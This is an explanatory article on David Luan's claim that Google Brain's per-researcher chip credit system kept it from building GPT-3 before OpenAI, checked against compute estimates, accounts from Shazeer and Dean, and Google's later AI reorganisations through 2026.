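# David Luan at Google Brain and his explanation of why OpenAI built GPT-3 first

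## Who is David Luan, and what did he do at Google?

David Luan is a technology executive who ran engineering at OpenAI while the company built GPT-2 and GPT-3, led Google's work on large language models for a little over a year from late 2020, and co-founded the start-up Adept in January 2022. He has since argued that Google had the people, ideas and chips to build GPT-3 first, but failed to because of how it divided the chips among its researchers. Few people have held senior jobs at both companies, which gives his account some credibility. How much depends partly on what he did at Google, which is less well documented than one might expect.

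A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A network that does this well enough can also answer questions, write and follow instructions. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, has 175 billion. GPT-3 and its successors are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer uses the surrounding tokens to determine what each token means in context. During training it processes all the tokens of a passage at once, so it can use very large numbers of chips in parallel.

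This is why compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, is important. Researchers measure it in chips and time, or as the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs). Google designs its own chips for this purpose, called TPUs. Google Brain was the company's deep learning research group until 2023, when Google merged it with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind.

### Before Google

Luan studied applied mathematics and political science at Yale and started his first company, Dextro, while in college. Dextro sold software that recognised what was happening in live video. Axon, the maker of Tasers and police body cameras, bought the company and made him a director of AI. He then joined OpenAI as roughly its 30th to 35th employee, he said in *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a March 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast. He said that on his second or third day, Greg Brockman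 and Ilya Sutskever asked him to manage the people who had been reporting to them.

Luan became vice president of engineering at OpenAI. According to the speaker biography on Masters of Scale's *David Luan* page, he held the job from 2017 to 2020 and led the fundamental research, language, supercomputing, reinforcement learning, safety and policy teams. The biography also credits him with "shipping" the image models CLIP and DALL-E, but OpenAI announced them in January 2021, after he had left, so the credit is presumably for work that began while he was there. He worked directly on GPT-2, helping its lead researcher, Alec Radford, finish the paper and giving the demonstration at the last pitch meeting before Microsoft invested in OpenAI. He told Latent Space that GPT-2 was the last paper he really got to work on before management took over, though the *David Luan* page on dblp, a computer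 science bibliography, also lists him as sixth of seven authors on *Generative Pretraining From Pixels* (2020). During GPT-3 he was a manager, watching it train and worrying that Google would get there first.

### The job at Google

The fullest dates for his time at Google come from Lessie, a website of machine-made professional profiles and therefore a weak source. It lists him as a director at Google Research, in charge of large models, from September 2020 to November 2021. These dates fit his own account, in which he speaks of "my year" leading Google's language model effort and says Adept started in January 2022.

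Accounts of Luan's title at Google differ. The most senior description, that he "co-led Google Brain", appears in the Masters of Scale biography and in the written introduction to the Latent Space interview. In the interview itself, one of the hosts described a smaller role, saying that Luan "briefly served as tech lead of large models". Saam Motamedi, a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that had backed Adept, introduced him at a 2022 event as having been at Google "leading a lot of large models efforts". The technology news site GeekWire wrote in February 2026 that he had "led Google's large language model effort". Luan told Latent Space that he co-led Google Brain, then immediately added that he "was one of the brain leads more broadly". A few minutes later, he used only the second description.

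Those two phrases describe different jobs. Someone who co-led Google Brain shared the top job at one of the largest AI research groups in the world, while one of the Brain leads could be any of a number of senior managers. Google's publications don't show which job he had, since the ones with his name on them give him no title and one lists him only under "Google Research, Brain Team". The safest reading is that he was a director-level manager in Google Brain who ran its large language model effort and was one of the group's several leads. None of these accounts names his manager or says how many people worked for him or which models his effort trained.

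At the Greylock event, according to the transcript in *Words into Action* (Motamedi, 2022), Luan recalled that when "we were training these models at Google" it became clear early on that a giant model could replace machine learning systems that people had spent a long time engineering by hand. Engineers fine-tuned the giant model, which means they trained it further on examples of one job. They then turned the result into a smaller model, since a giant one costs too much to run for every user. The small model replaced the old system and "would just end up outperforming" it.

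Luan named no product and gave no figures. By then he was chief executive of a company whose whole business depended on large models, and he was speaking at an event hosted by one of its investors. Still, the claim is plausible, and it suggests that he saw large models as immediately useful to Google's products. He says that during this year he also came to understand the internal market in which Brain researchers spent credits on chips, a system he later blamed for Google's failure.

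### Scratchpads

Luan co-wrote two research papers during his time at Google. The earlier one, *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021), dealt with an odd weakness in the models of the day. GPT-3 could write fluent prose but, given only a few examples, could not reliably add two numbers of more than three digits. Other models could write a short Python program and then fail to predict what it would print.

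Nye and colleagues traced this partly to the way people were using transformers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of arithmetic before producing each token. If it has to give the answer immediately, a long sum gets no more computation than a short one. They kept the network the same but changed the task, training the model to write out its working in a space they called a scratchpad before giving the answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the scratchpad gives it more computing time on hard problems and a place to keep intermediate results.

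Their example is 29 + 57, which the model works through as a child would at school, from the right-hand column to the left:

| Step | Digits left to add | Answer so far | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 29 + 57 | (none) | 0 |
| 9 + 7 = 16 | 2 + 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 | (none) | 86 | 0 |

The researchers trained the model on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits with the working written out this way. In the test, it was given only the sum and had to produce the working and the answer. They tried models from 2 million to 1 billion parameters. Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad could do the sums, while models trained to answer directly failed even at the largest size. On sums of nine and ten digits, longer than any in the training data, the direct models failed completely, and larger scratchpad models did better than smaller ones.

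The scratchpad seems to help because the model writes out its steps as it answers, rather than because training data with every step spelled out is more informative. To test this, the researchers took a model trained with the scratchpad and trained it again to answer directly. It did no better than a model that had never seen the steps.

On harder tasks, the scratchpad improved scores, but they remained low. After seeing four examples of evaluating polynomials, a model with 137 billion parameters got 8.8% right when answering directly and 20.1% with a scratchpad. A smaller model trained on the task improved from 31.8% to 50.7%. For Python programs, the scratchpad recorded each line of code that ran and the value of each variable after it. With only 374 training problems, the model correctly predicted the output on 5.1% of the test problems using a scratchpad, compared with 10.3% when answering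 directly. The researchers then had the model write about 17,000 more programs and ran them to get correct records for training. This raised the scratchpad score to 17.3%, and adding records from two more collections of code raised it to 26.6%, the best result. The test covered only programs whose record fitted into 512 tokens.

The scratchpad idea has stayed relevant longer than the paper's numerical results. As a next step, Nye and colleagues suggested using reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct answers and letting it learn how to use the scratchpad on its own. This is roughly how laboratories have trained "reasoning" models since 2024. A September 2026 survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, still credits the 2021 paper with the technique and treats it as a form of working memory. It criticizes the technique because nothing in a scratchpad checks whether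 one step follows from the last, and because the model pursues only one line of working.

Luan probably did not do much of the technical work on the scratchpad paper. He is tenth of twelve authors, in a field where the first author has usually done the most. The first author was Maxwell Nye, an MIT student visiting Google, and the last was Augustus Odena of Google Brain. The acknowledgements don't specify who did what, but those in a closely related Google paper from a few months earlier do. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) credits Nye with most of the code for the experiments on predicting what programs do, which the scratchpad work took up again, and Odena with much of the rest of the experimental code. It does not list Luan as a contributor. As a manager, he may well have found the chips or freed up time for the scratchpad project, but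 no published account says so. He did co-author the scratchpad paper with Odena and Nye just before he started Adept, and GeekWire lists both men among the company's co-founders.

### PaLM

The other paper describes PaLM, short for Pathways Language Model, which Google announced on 4 April 2022. PaLM has 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. Narang and Chowdhery wrote in Google's announcement, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (2022), that the training data came from web pages, books, Wikipedia, conversations and computer code, and that 22% of the text was in languages other than English. The data totalled 780 billion tokens, according to Synced's *Google Trains a 540B Parameter Language Model With Pathways, Achieving ‘Breakthrough Performance’* (2022). Google trained the model on 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips, the most TPUs anyone had used for one training run until then.

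A rule of thumb from the GPT-3 paper turns these figures into an estimate of total compute. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, count one multiplication and one addition for each parameter each time the model reads a token. They then triple that to cover the backward pass, in which training works out how to adjust the parameters. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

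6 × (540 × 10⁹ parameters) × (780 × 10⁹ tokens) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

The same rule gives 3.14 × 10²³ for GPT-3, so PaLM took about eight times as much. (The rule leaves out the attention step, which typically adds less than a tenth.)

PaLM beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 standard English-language tests. It also benefited from chain-of-thought prompting, a technique similar to the scratchpad, in which the user shows the model a few problems with the reasoning written out, without training it further. With eight such examples, PaLM solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that was specially trained on 7,500 such problems and used a calculator and a separate answer-checker. Children aged nine to twelve average about 60%.

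There is no good evidence that Luan led PaLM. dblp lists him fortieth of the paper's 67 authors. Narang and Chowdhery thank him as one of several dozen team members and separately thank five advisers, including Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research; Luan is not one of the five. PaLM may have grown out of the effort he had been running, since he had been in charge of large language models at Google. But that connection appears in neither the announcement nor his own account to Latent Space, and if Lessie's dates are right, he had left about five months before Google made PaLM public.

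## How does Luan explain OpenAI's lead over Google?

Luan attributes OpenAI's lead to the way Google organised research. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, worked at Google and had already given a talk about wanting a trillion-parameter model. But by Luan's account, no one at Google would commit enough of its people and chips to one model. He made this case most fully to Latent Space in March 2024 and returned to parts of it in two later podcast interviews.

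### From small groups to large projects

Luan divides AI research into periods and calls everything before 2012 "prehistory". He doesn't explain the date, but that year a neural network by three researchers at the University of Toronto easily won a contest in recognising objects in photographs, and much of the field then took up deep learning. One of the three was Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist. From 2012 to 2017, Luan says, "you and your three best friends" could write a paper that changed the world.

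Luan credits Google Brain with being very good at bottom-up research. According to Recall's *Why Nvidia Will Enter the Model Space* (2024), a machine-made summary of his June 2024 interview on the venture capital podcast 20VC, he said that Google Brain hired brilliant scientists, let them work on whichever open problems they liked and encouraged them to share ideas. He credits this approach with producing the transformer. Another machine-made summary, of 20VC's *Why Foundation Model Performance is Not Diminishing But Models Are Commoditising* (2024), likens the Google Brain of those years to Bell Labs, the telephone company laboratory whose researchers invented the transistor.

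Before the transformer, researchers needed one kind of network for images, another for text and another for playing games. The transformer, which Google invented, could do all of these jobs. Luan argues that the field then had less need for new designs and more to gain from pushing the existing one as far as possible, which made Google's way of working outdated.

Luan says most laboratories missed this in 2017 but OpenAI noticed it, largely because Sutskever kept saying that data centres would one day cover the world. But he also told Latent Space that although OpenAI had the conviction early, it became clear that this was the right approach only when results came in.

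OpenAI also needed to distinguish itself from Google Brain. When Luan arrived, he had to explain why it was more than a smaller Google Brain for people who lived in San Francisco and didn't want to commute to Google's offices in Mountain View. He answered by focusing the company on "giant swings and bets". It would leave some room for bottom-up research, but mostly it would choose a few big scientific results and do whatever it took to achieve them. A small laboratory that copied Google Brain would probably have remained a lesser version of it, so OpenAI had more reason than Google to try something else.

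On 20VC, Luan compared this method with the Apollo programme, in which the United States assembled a huge workforce to put people on the Moon. The problems OpenAI chose were controlling a robot hand, winning at the video game Dota and scaling up GPT. Luan also discussed the method in February 2025 on the podcast of the venture capital firm Redpoint. According to a machine-made summary of that interview, OpenAI also put researchers and engineers on the same teams from the start, whereas the older approach relied on individual researchers.

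The Apollo comparison fits the staffing better than it fits the risk. NASA knew what success would look like and understood most of the physics. OpenAI did not know what a larger language model would be able to do, and of the three projects only GPT became its main business. It later disbanded its robotics team. (Luan adds a third period, led by companies that develop models and products together, which is part of why he started Adept.)

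### A paper with almost nothing new in it

Luan's best example of the new attitude is the 2019 GPT-2 paper. While he and Alec Radford were finishing it, they noticed how short the section describing the model was. As Luan remembers it, the section said in about a paragraph that this was a standard decoder-only transformer with a few particular settings. (A decoder-only transformer reads text in order and predicts what comes next. The original transformer, which Google built for translation, had a second part that read the whole source sentence first.) Luan is "pretty sure" that no reasonably respectable machine learning paper had ever had a shorter model section. The two men expected the field's veterans to hate the paper and ask why they had bothered.

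GPT-2 differed from its predecessor in scale and data. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many, and OpenAI trained it on a newly collected set of web pages. Luan told Latent Space that OpenAI cared only about solving problems in AI, and he contrasted this with papers that dress up a few very simple ideas in mathematical language. He also said that laboratories learn a great deal by training at the largest scale, but that much of it goes unpublished and some of it would not fit into an ordinary academic paper. If he is right, a researcher whose reputation depends on publishing new ideas has little reason to spend a year scaling up an old one. Luan doesn't explicitly draw that conclusion about Google, but it follows from his description of it as a place where small groups of friends write papers.

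In February 2025, Luan said in Unsupervised Learning's *DeepSeek’s Significance, What’s Next for Agents & Lessons from OpenAI* that the job of a modern AI laboratory "is to build a factory that reliably turns out models". He thinks engineering accounts for much of the progress, although people are drawn to algorithms because they seem exciting. One example of this engineering is keeping a huge cluster of chips running for long enough, without the other machines wasting much time when one fails. He had earlier praised OpenAI's supercomputing team and its close ties to the chip maker Nvidia for similar reasons. A chip's advertised speed is a maximum, and a good team gets closer to that speed in practice.

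In the same 2025 interview, Luan said he had changed his mind about how long a technical lead lasts. He used to think that a company ahead in text would go on to win in images, reasoning and agents. But he had seen "so little compounding", because the laboratories were all trying similar ideas. Unpublished knowledge and better engineering may have helped OpenAI reach GPT-3 first, but on his later view they would not have been enough to keep Google behind.

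### The research leader as portfolio allocator

Luan told Latent Space that as a research leader he saw himself as "a little bit of a portfolio allocator". He tried to persuade very clever people to gather around a small number of good ideas. As some of the ideas began to work, he moved resources towards them and started to close down the others. He wanted to reach what he calls critical mass, meaning enough people and chips on one project to train a model at the largest feasible scale. In 2025, when he was working for Amazon, he used the phrase again to defend the way the company had hired him from Adept. He said that companies like Amazon needed "critical mass on both talent and compute", according to TechCrunch's *Amazon AGI Labs chief defends his reverse acquihire*.

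"That muscle did not exist during my time at Google," Luan said. If it had, he thinks, Google's leaders would have told Shazeer that he was brilliant, that he knew how to scale these models up and that he could have "half of all of our TPUs", and Google "would have destroyed" OpenAI. Luan says he feared this at the time. Shazeer also had a decoder-only transformer, and Luan assumed that OpenAI was probably duplicating Shazeer's work and would finish second.

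The counterfactual is plausible, but it is easier to believe in hindsight, because Luan singles out Shazeer after learning that large transformers worked. A Google manager in 2018 would have had many brilliant researchers to choose from, most of them with ideas that also sounded promising, and giving one of them half the chips would have meant turning down many others. Luan's explanation also treats the quality of research management as the decisive difference between the two companies, and he managed research at OpenAI.

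Luan seems to have joined Google about four months after GPT-3 came out, so he did not see how Google divided its chips while OpenAI was building the model. He is inferring that Google divided them in much the same way as it did after he arrived, which is a reasonable inference about a large organisation.

### The credit marketplace

Google Brain allocated chips through a "brain credit marketplace". Each researcher had a credit, which bought a number of chips that depended on supply and demand. One credit was enough for an ordinary experiment but far too little for a giant model. Luan said that to train one, you had to convince "19 or 20 of your colleagues not to do work".

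Luan describes the market in a few sentences and omits details such as how often people received new credits, whether they could save or lend them, and whether a manager could overrule the market for an important project. The last omission matters most, because an override would make it a very different system. One of the Latent Space hosts pointed out that any organisation short of chips needs some way to share them, and that the alternative to an open market is often political favours. Luan did not really dispute this. He complains that nobody at Google was deciding how to allocate the chips, so a large project could happen only if enough individuals volunteered theirs.

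A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The figures for the pool are invented for illustration. Suppose twenty researchers share 2,000 of Google's TPU v3 chips, so that each person's credit buys 100. A TPU v3 can perform at most 123 trillion operations per second. Suppose that training achieves 35% of this. One researcher's share then delivers:

100 chips × (123 × 10¹²) × 0.35 ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

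GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations to train. On one share, that takes:

(3.14 × 10²³) ÷ (4.3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 7.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 2.3 years

| Chips on the model | Colleagues who give up their share | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.3 years |
| 200 | 1 | 14 months |
| 1,000 | 9 | 84 days |
| 1,900 | 18 | 44 days |
| 2,000 | 19 | 42 days |

A researcher who started training with a single share on the day OpenAI published GPT-3 would have finished in September 2022, five months after Google announced PaLM. Assuming a different efficiency would change all the times in the table by the same factor. At 20% efficiency, for example, training would take four years with a single share and 74 days with the whole pool.

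The same share would have been plenty for the research that made Google Brain famous. The 2017 transformer paper estimates that its largest model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, which 100 of these chips could do in about an hour and a half. GPT-3 took nearly 14,000 times as many. Dividing chips equally therefore works while small experiments can lead to big discoveries, but it rules out an important experiment that needs everyone's chips at once.

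### Why colleagues would keep their chips

The only reason Luan gives for why the colleagues would refuse is that they would have to stop work. The example suggests other reasons, though he doesn't state them.

If the last of the nineteen researchers to be asked agrees, she gives up six weeks of her own research, and the model finishes about two days sooner. If Google then lets its researchers use the model, she can use it whether or not she helped. She would therefore do better to keep her chips, and so would anyone else in her position.

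If the first colleague to be asked agrees and nobody follows, he has stopped his own work for a model that will still take 14 months. He might be happy to join if he knew that eighteen others would too, but they are also waiting to see who else joins. Taking turns would not help much either, since the last person in the queue would wait more than two years.

Career incentives make this worse. A researcher who gives up her chips becomes one of many names on somebody else's paper, when she might have been first author of her own. Before GPT-3, nobody could promise her that the giant model would be worth the effort. All twenty researchers could agree that Google should train one and still each have a good reason to continue their own work.

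A leader who can assign the chips avoids this problem, because nobody has to volunteer. The leader can also promise the nineteen a real part in the project and make sure it counts towards their promotions. But nineteen other projects still stop for six weeks, and one of them might have been the next transformer. Luan's method does better than the marketplace only if the person allocating the chips picks the right project, or at least quickly notices a wrong choice.

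## Is his explanation right?

Noam Shazeer, the researcher who Luan thinks should have had half of Google's chips, has confirmed that the credit system existed, though he also thinks it had advantages. In February 2025, when he was one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* that Google Brain shared out its chips like a universal basic income: "basically everyone had one credit and you could pool them". Patel had asked about the secret of a long career, not about Luan or GPT-3, so Shazeer wasn't answering an accusation. He had also known Google Brain for much longer than Luan had, having joined it in 2012.

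Shazeer likes the system because it let people give up on bad ideas. A researcher with one credit keeps it whether her project succeeds or fails, so she loses nothing by dropping the project. If leaders hand out the chips, she may lose some of hers by admitting failure. Shazeer said Gemini has been "mostly top-down", and he thinks this has increased collaboration and reduced duplicated work. But its leaders hear from hundreds of groups that all report great progress and ask for more chips. He wants Google to use some of each method.

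His complaint about Gemini is also a problem for Luan's idea of the research leader as a portfolio allocator. Such a leader relies largely on the people who want the chips to learn which ideas are working. This is easier in a company the size of OpenAI in 2019 than on Gemini, whose first technical report has about ten pages of authors.

Shazeer was a Google executive talking about Google with a colleague beside him, so some of his praise may be politeness. He also didn't say whether he had ever asked for the chips to train a giant language model and failed to get them, which would be the most useful thing to know.

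Jeff Dean came closer to agreeing with Luan. He ran Google's AI research while OpenAI was building GPT-3, so he was partly responsible for any failure. When a host put Luan's argument to him in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, in February 2026, Dean said he would "somewhat agree". He said he had once written a one-page memo telling colleagues that "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources". Google Brain and the rest of Google Research had separate teams for language models and for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and DeepMind had its own projects. These separate efforts divided Google's best people as well as its chips. Dean proposed that they all train one multimodal model together, and this became Gemini. He chose the name, Latin for "twins", partly because two organisations were coming together.

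But Dean was describing a later and different problem. His DeepMind examples are Chinchilla and Flamingo, which were published in the spring of 2022, two years after GPT-3. These were established projects with plenty of chips, and DeepMind was a separate organisation from Google Brain. Merging several large teams does not require anyone to persuade 19 colleagues to give up their credits. Dean's memo supports the general claim that Google spread its efforts too thinly, but it doesn't explain why Google had no GPT-3 in 2020.

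### What Google trained instead

Google published several very large models around the time of GPT-3. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, October 2019) introduced T5, whose largest version had 11 billion parameters, seven times as many as GPT-2. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, January 2020) introduced the chatbot Meena. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, June 2020) described a translation model with 600 billion parameters, and *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, January 2021) described one with 1.6 trillion. Shazeer was an author of three of the four papers and had been talking about a trillion-parameter model for years before *Switch Transformers*.

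| Model | Published | Parameters | Type | Training compute (operations) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | October 2019 | 11 billion | dense | 3.3 × 10²² | a tenth |
| Meena | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | dense | 1.1 to 1.6 × 10²³ | a third to a half |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | dense | 3.14 × 10²³ | |
| GShard | June 2020 | 600 billion | sparse | about 1.5 × 10²² | a twentieth |
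| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | sparse | no total published | |

The T5 figure comes from the GPT-3 paper. The figures for Meena and GShard are estimates from what their papers disclose. Google trained Meena for 30 days on 1,024 TPU v3 chips. If the chips ran at 35% of their maximum speed, that comes to:

1,024 chips × (123 × 10¹²) × 0.35 × (2.6 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ operations

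The higher figure comes from multiplying Meena's parameters by the roughly 10 trillion tokens it read, and then by six.

Meena is the hardest case for Luan's explanation. Four months before OpenAI published GPT-3, Google had used at least a third as much compute to train a single chatbot. But Meena was a small model trained on the same 61 billion tokens of online conversation 164 times, whereas GPT-3 was a huge model trained on about 300 billion tokens, most of them only once or a few times. At the same efficiency, Meena's chips could have trained GPT-3 in about 82 days.

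The paper doesn't explain how the Meena team got those chips. If the researchers pooled their credits, pooling could work on a large scale. If a manager gave them the chips, Google had a way around the market. Either answer weakens Luan's claim that the credit system ruled out giant models.

The same figures also partly support his explanation. T5, Meena and GShard together used between half and two-thirds as much compute as GPT-3, and each had a different aim.

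### Why the parameter counts mislead

Google overtook OpenAI in parameter count within about a month, but GShard and Switch Transformer are sparse models, so their counts aren't directly comparable with GPT-3's. In a dense model such as GPT-3, every token passes through all of the main layers' parameters. A sparse model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router chooses which of them will process each token. GShard's largest model has 2,048 experts in each sparse layer and sends each token to at most two of them. Switch Transformer sends each token to one. Doubling the number of experts therefore nearly doubles the parameters but barely changes the amount of arithmetic per token.

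According to the Switch Transformer paper, its largest model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, does 890 billion operations on a passage of text, while T5-11B does 6.3 trillion. The Switch Transformer has more than 140 times as many parameters as T5-11B but does about a seventh of the arithmetic. GPT-3 does about 32 times as much arithmetic per token as T5-11B, or roughly 200 times as much as the largest Switch Transformer.

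The extra parameters are still useful, since they let a model store more without making it much slower. Many of today's largest models are sparse for this reason, and a researcher with a limited number of chips had good reason to work on the idea. But the resulting models were not substitutes for GPT-3. The GShard model translated other languages into English. T5 and Switch Transformer mainly learned to fill in missing text, and researchers then fine-tuned them for particular tasks. GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training.

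### Chips or a decision?

Google seems to have been held back more by not deciding to build one large, dense, general-purpose model than by a shortage of chips. It already believed that bigger models would work better. Dean told Latent Space that he had been pushing to make neural networks bigger since he started working on them at Google in 2011, and for years his team's motto was "bigger model, more data, better results".

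But few people at Google seem to have wanted a model like GPT-3. In Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, Yi Tay recalls that when he joined Google at the end of 2019, much of the work around him was fine-tuning models such as T5. He also remembers that learning from a few examples in the prompt became a research topic only with GPT-3. If so, a manager who could assign every chip at Google Brain in 2019 might well have used them to build a better T5.

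Tay's own work suggests that the limits on individuals later became looser, or were never as tight as Luan implies. During the December 2021 holidays he began working on UL2, a language model that reached 20 billion parameters. He called it a personal project and said he "used the compute that I had". The UL2 paper reports that the model read about a trillion tokens. Like T5, it has separate parts for reading and writing, so each token passes through only about half of the parameters and the usual six operations become three:

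3 × (20 × 10⁹ parameters) × (1 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 6 × 10²² operations

That is about a fifth of GPT-3's compute. Tay had newer and faster chips than anyone at Google had in 2019, and he didn't say whether colleagues lent him any. Even so, this is a lot of compute for a personal project, and he had it only a month or so after Luan apparently left.

Luan could reply that he was complaining about exactly this lack of a decision, and the record supports that part of his account. The credits matter less, because they made it harder for a researcher to assemble a giant project without leadership's direction but would not have stopped a determined leader from ordering one.

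Luan's evidence also has limits. He joined Google only after GPT-3, so Shazeer and Tay are better witnesses to what happened there before it. When he gave his fullest account, he was running Adept, which competed with Google for researchers, and a story about a small, focused company beating a large, scattered one would have helped him recruit. His claims are worth checking for that reason, but the basic facts hold up. Shazeer confirms the credits, and Dean, who had reason to disagree, accepts some of his diagnosis.

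### Was Google too cautious?

Google's reluctance to release chatbots is the main rival explanation. Dean told Patel that employees could use the chatbot Meena internally before ChatGPT existed, and that many chatted with it over lunch during the pandemic lockdowns. But Meena's replies included made-up claims and were sometimes offensive. Because Google had built its reputation on search, it wanted answers to be right nearly all the time. Dean also admitted that Google hadn't appreciated how useful a chatbot could be for tasks people wouldn't use a search engine for, such as writing a note to a vet.

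Shazeer is central to Luan's story, but his departure fits this explanation better than it fits Luan's. He reportedly left over Google's refusal to launch a chatbot rather than over a lack of chips. In March 2023 Kruppa and Schechner reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had led the work on Meena, had pressed Google to release their chatbot. Executives refused, saying it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two men left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

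Google's caution about releasing models explains why OpenAI launched ChatGPT first, but it is a poor explanation for why OpenAI built GPT-3 first. A lab can train a model without releasing it, as Google did with Meena, and Google was publishing papers about its largest models throughout this period. If it had trained a dense model as big as GPT-3 by mid-2020, it would probably have published a paper about that too.

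There may be an indirect connection, because a team that wants a thousand chips for three months has a weaker case if the company can't imagine selling the result. If Google underestimated how useful these models would be, as Dean says, that could have delayed both the model and the product.

### What happened when Google centralised

Google later tried something close to Luan's remedy. In April 2023 it merged Google Brain with DeepMind, predicting that one focused team backed by Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". A year later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the most compute-intensive model building into the merged group. In his note to staff, published as Google's *Building for our AI future*, he also wrote that unifying the infrastructure teams had allowed "smarter compute allocation".

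For a while the results were good. *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in The Business Times, reports that Gemini briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025. The following February, Demis Hassabis, who had led the merged group from the start, told Fortune (2026) that "we've really got into our groove".

The merger probably helped, but Google changed several other things in those two and a half years. It brought Shazeer back in 2024 and spent far more on chips. Google also already knew from ChatGPT what to build, so Gemini's success doesn't show that a more centralised Google would have picked the right project in 2019.

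The lead didn't last. In June 2026 Shazeer left again, this time for OpenAI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he had wanted to work with Shazeer since the company began (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). By August Google had delayed its next flagship model by two months because it still trailed its rivals in areas such as coding, two people told Reuters.

On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chair and hand daily operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer. Dean was leaving to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, his collaborator of more than two decades. Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini with Dean and Shazeer, went with them, as did Quoc Le, an early member of Google Brain. Nolan (2026) adds in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*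 that the Nobel laureate John Jumper had already gone to Anthropic.

Peers, however, argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the change at the top meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day.

The harshest verdict came from SemiAnalysis, which sells research on chips and AI to investors. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) blamed "poor compute allocation", among other things. It estimates that Google is selling more than a fifth of the TPUs it ships between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, one of Gemini's main competitors. It argues that Google Cloud, which rents and sells computing power, has beaten DeepMind in a long fight over chips. *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖, 2026) also describes the two divisions as competing for resources.

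This is nearly the opposite of Luan's complaint that nobody was directing the chips. In the SemiAnalysis account, Google's leaders have plenty of control over the chips and use it to earn money from other companies' models. That may be a sensible business decision, since Kan and colleagues themselves put Google Cloud's growth at 82% in a year. But the decision shows that central control helps a project only if the people in charge prefer it to the alternatives.

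SemiAnalysis also put Google's chances of catching up at "basically zero", which soon looked too confident. Google skipped the delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro and unveiled Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). *Gemini 4能追回多少？* (黄, 2026) lists Google's published scores. Argon got 77.9% on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, against 74.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, it led by almost nine points.

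Bloomberg reported, however, that some Google employees who had used Argon found it weaker in practice than its scores suggested, especially at coding. 鲍's *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑* reports that others inside the company thought it had caught up with the best models. Schoon's (2026) *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* reports that Google rejected the criticism. On 18 November, Google introduced Gemini 4 Neon, a cheaper model in the series for complex coding and analysis.

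## Why did he leave to build models that take actions, and what came of it?

Luan blames the credit marketplace for Google's failure to build GPT-3, but he doesn't give it as his reason for leaving. He explains starting Adept in January 2022 by what language models couldn't do and what sort of company could fix that. In 2022 he talked mostly about the models. The argument about companies comes mainly from interviews in March 2024, when Adept was trying to attract staff and new kinds of customers.

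### Models that pretend to act

Adept announced itself on 26 April 2022, with $65 million from investors led by Greylock and Addition. It said it was building "a natural language interface to everyday software tools". Luan's co-founders included Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, two of the transformer's inventors. Seven members of the founding team had worked at Google Brain, according to Tech Brew's *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you* (2022).

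Luan gave his technical reason at Greylock's event that September. He told Motamedi that if you ask a language model to do something in the real world, it will "kind of just pretend", because it has no proper sense of what an action is or what your computer allows. He later gave the example of ordering a pizza. The model was trained on many conversations between customers and pizzerias, so it replies as a pizzeria's employee would, but it doesn't place an order because it isn't connected to a website. Adept planned to train a model on the actions people take on computers, much as OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on text.

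He also wanted new data because he expected every laboratory to have roughly the same web text within a couple of years. People's use of software was a source of data that the others didn't have.

The idea predates Adept. Luan told Unsupervised Learning in 2025 that while at Google he had started working on what is now called tool use, letting a model decide when to call other software. In Heath's *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, an August 2025 interview for The Verge, he said the language model effort he led at Google had trained PaLM. This is the clearest link between his job and PaLM, though it is only his own brief recollection.

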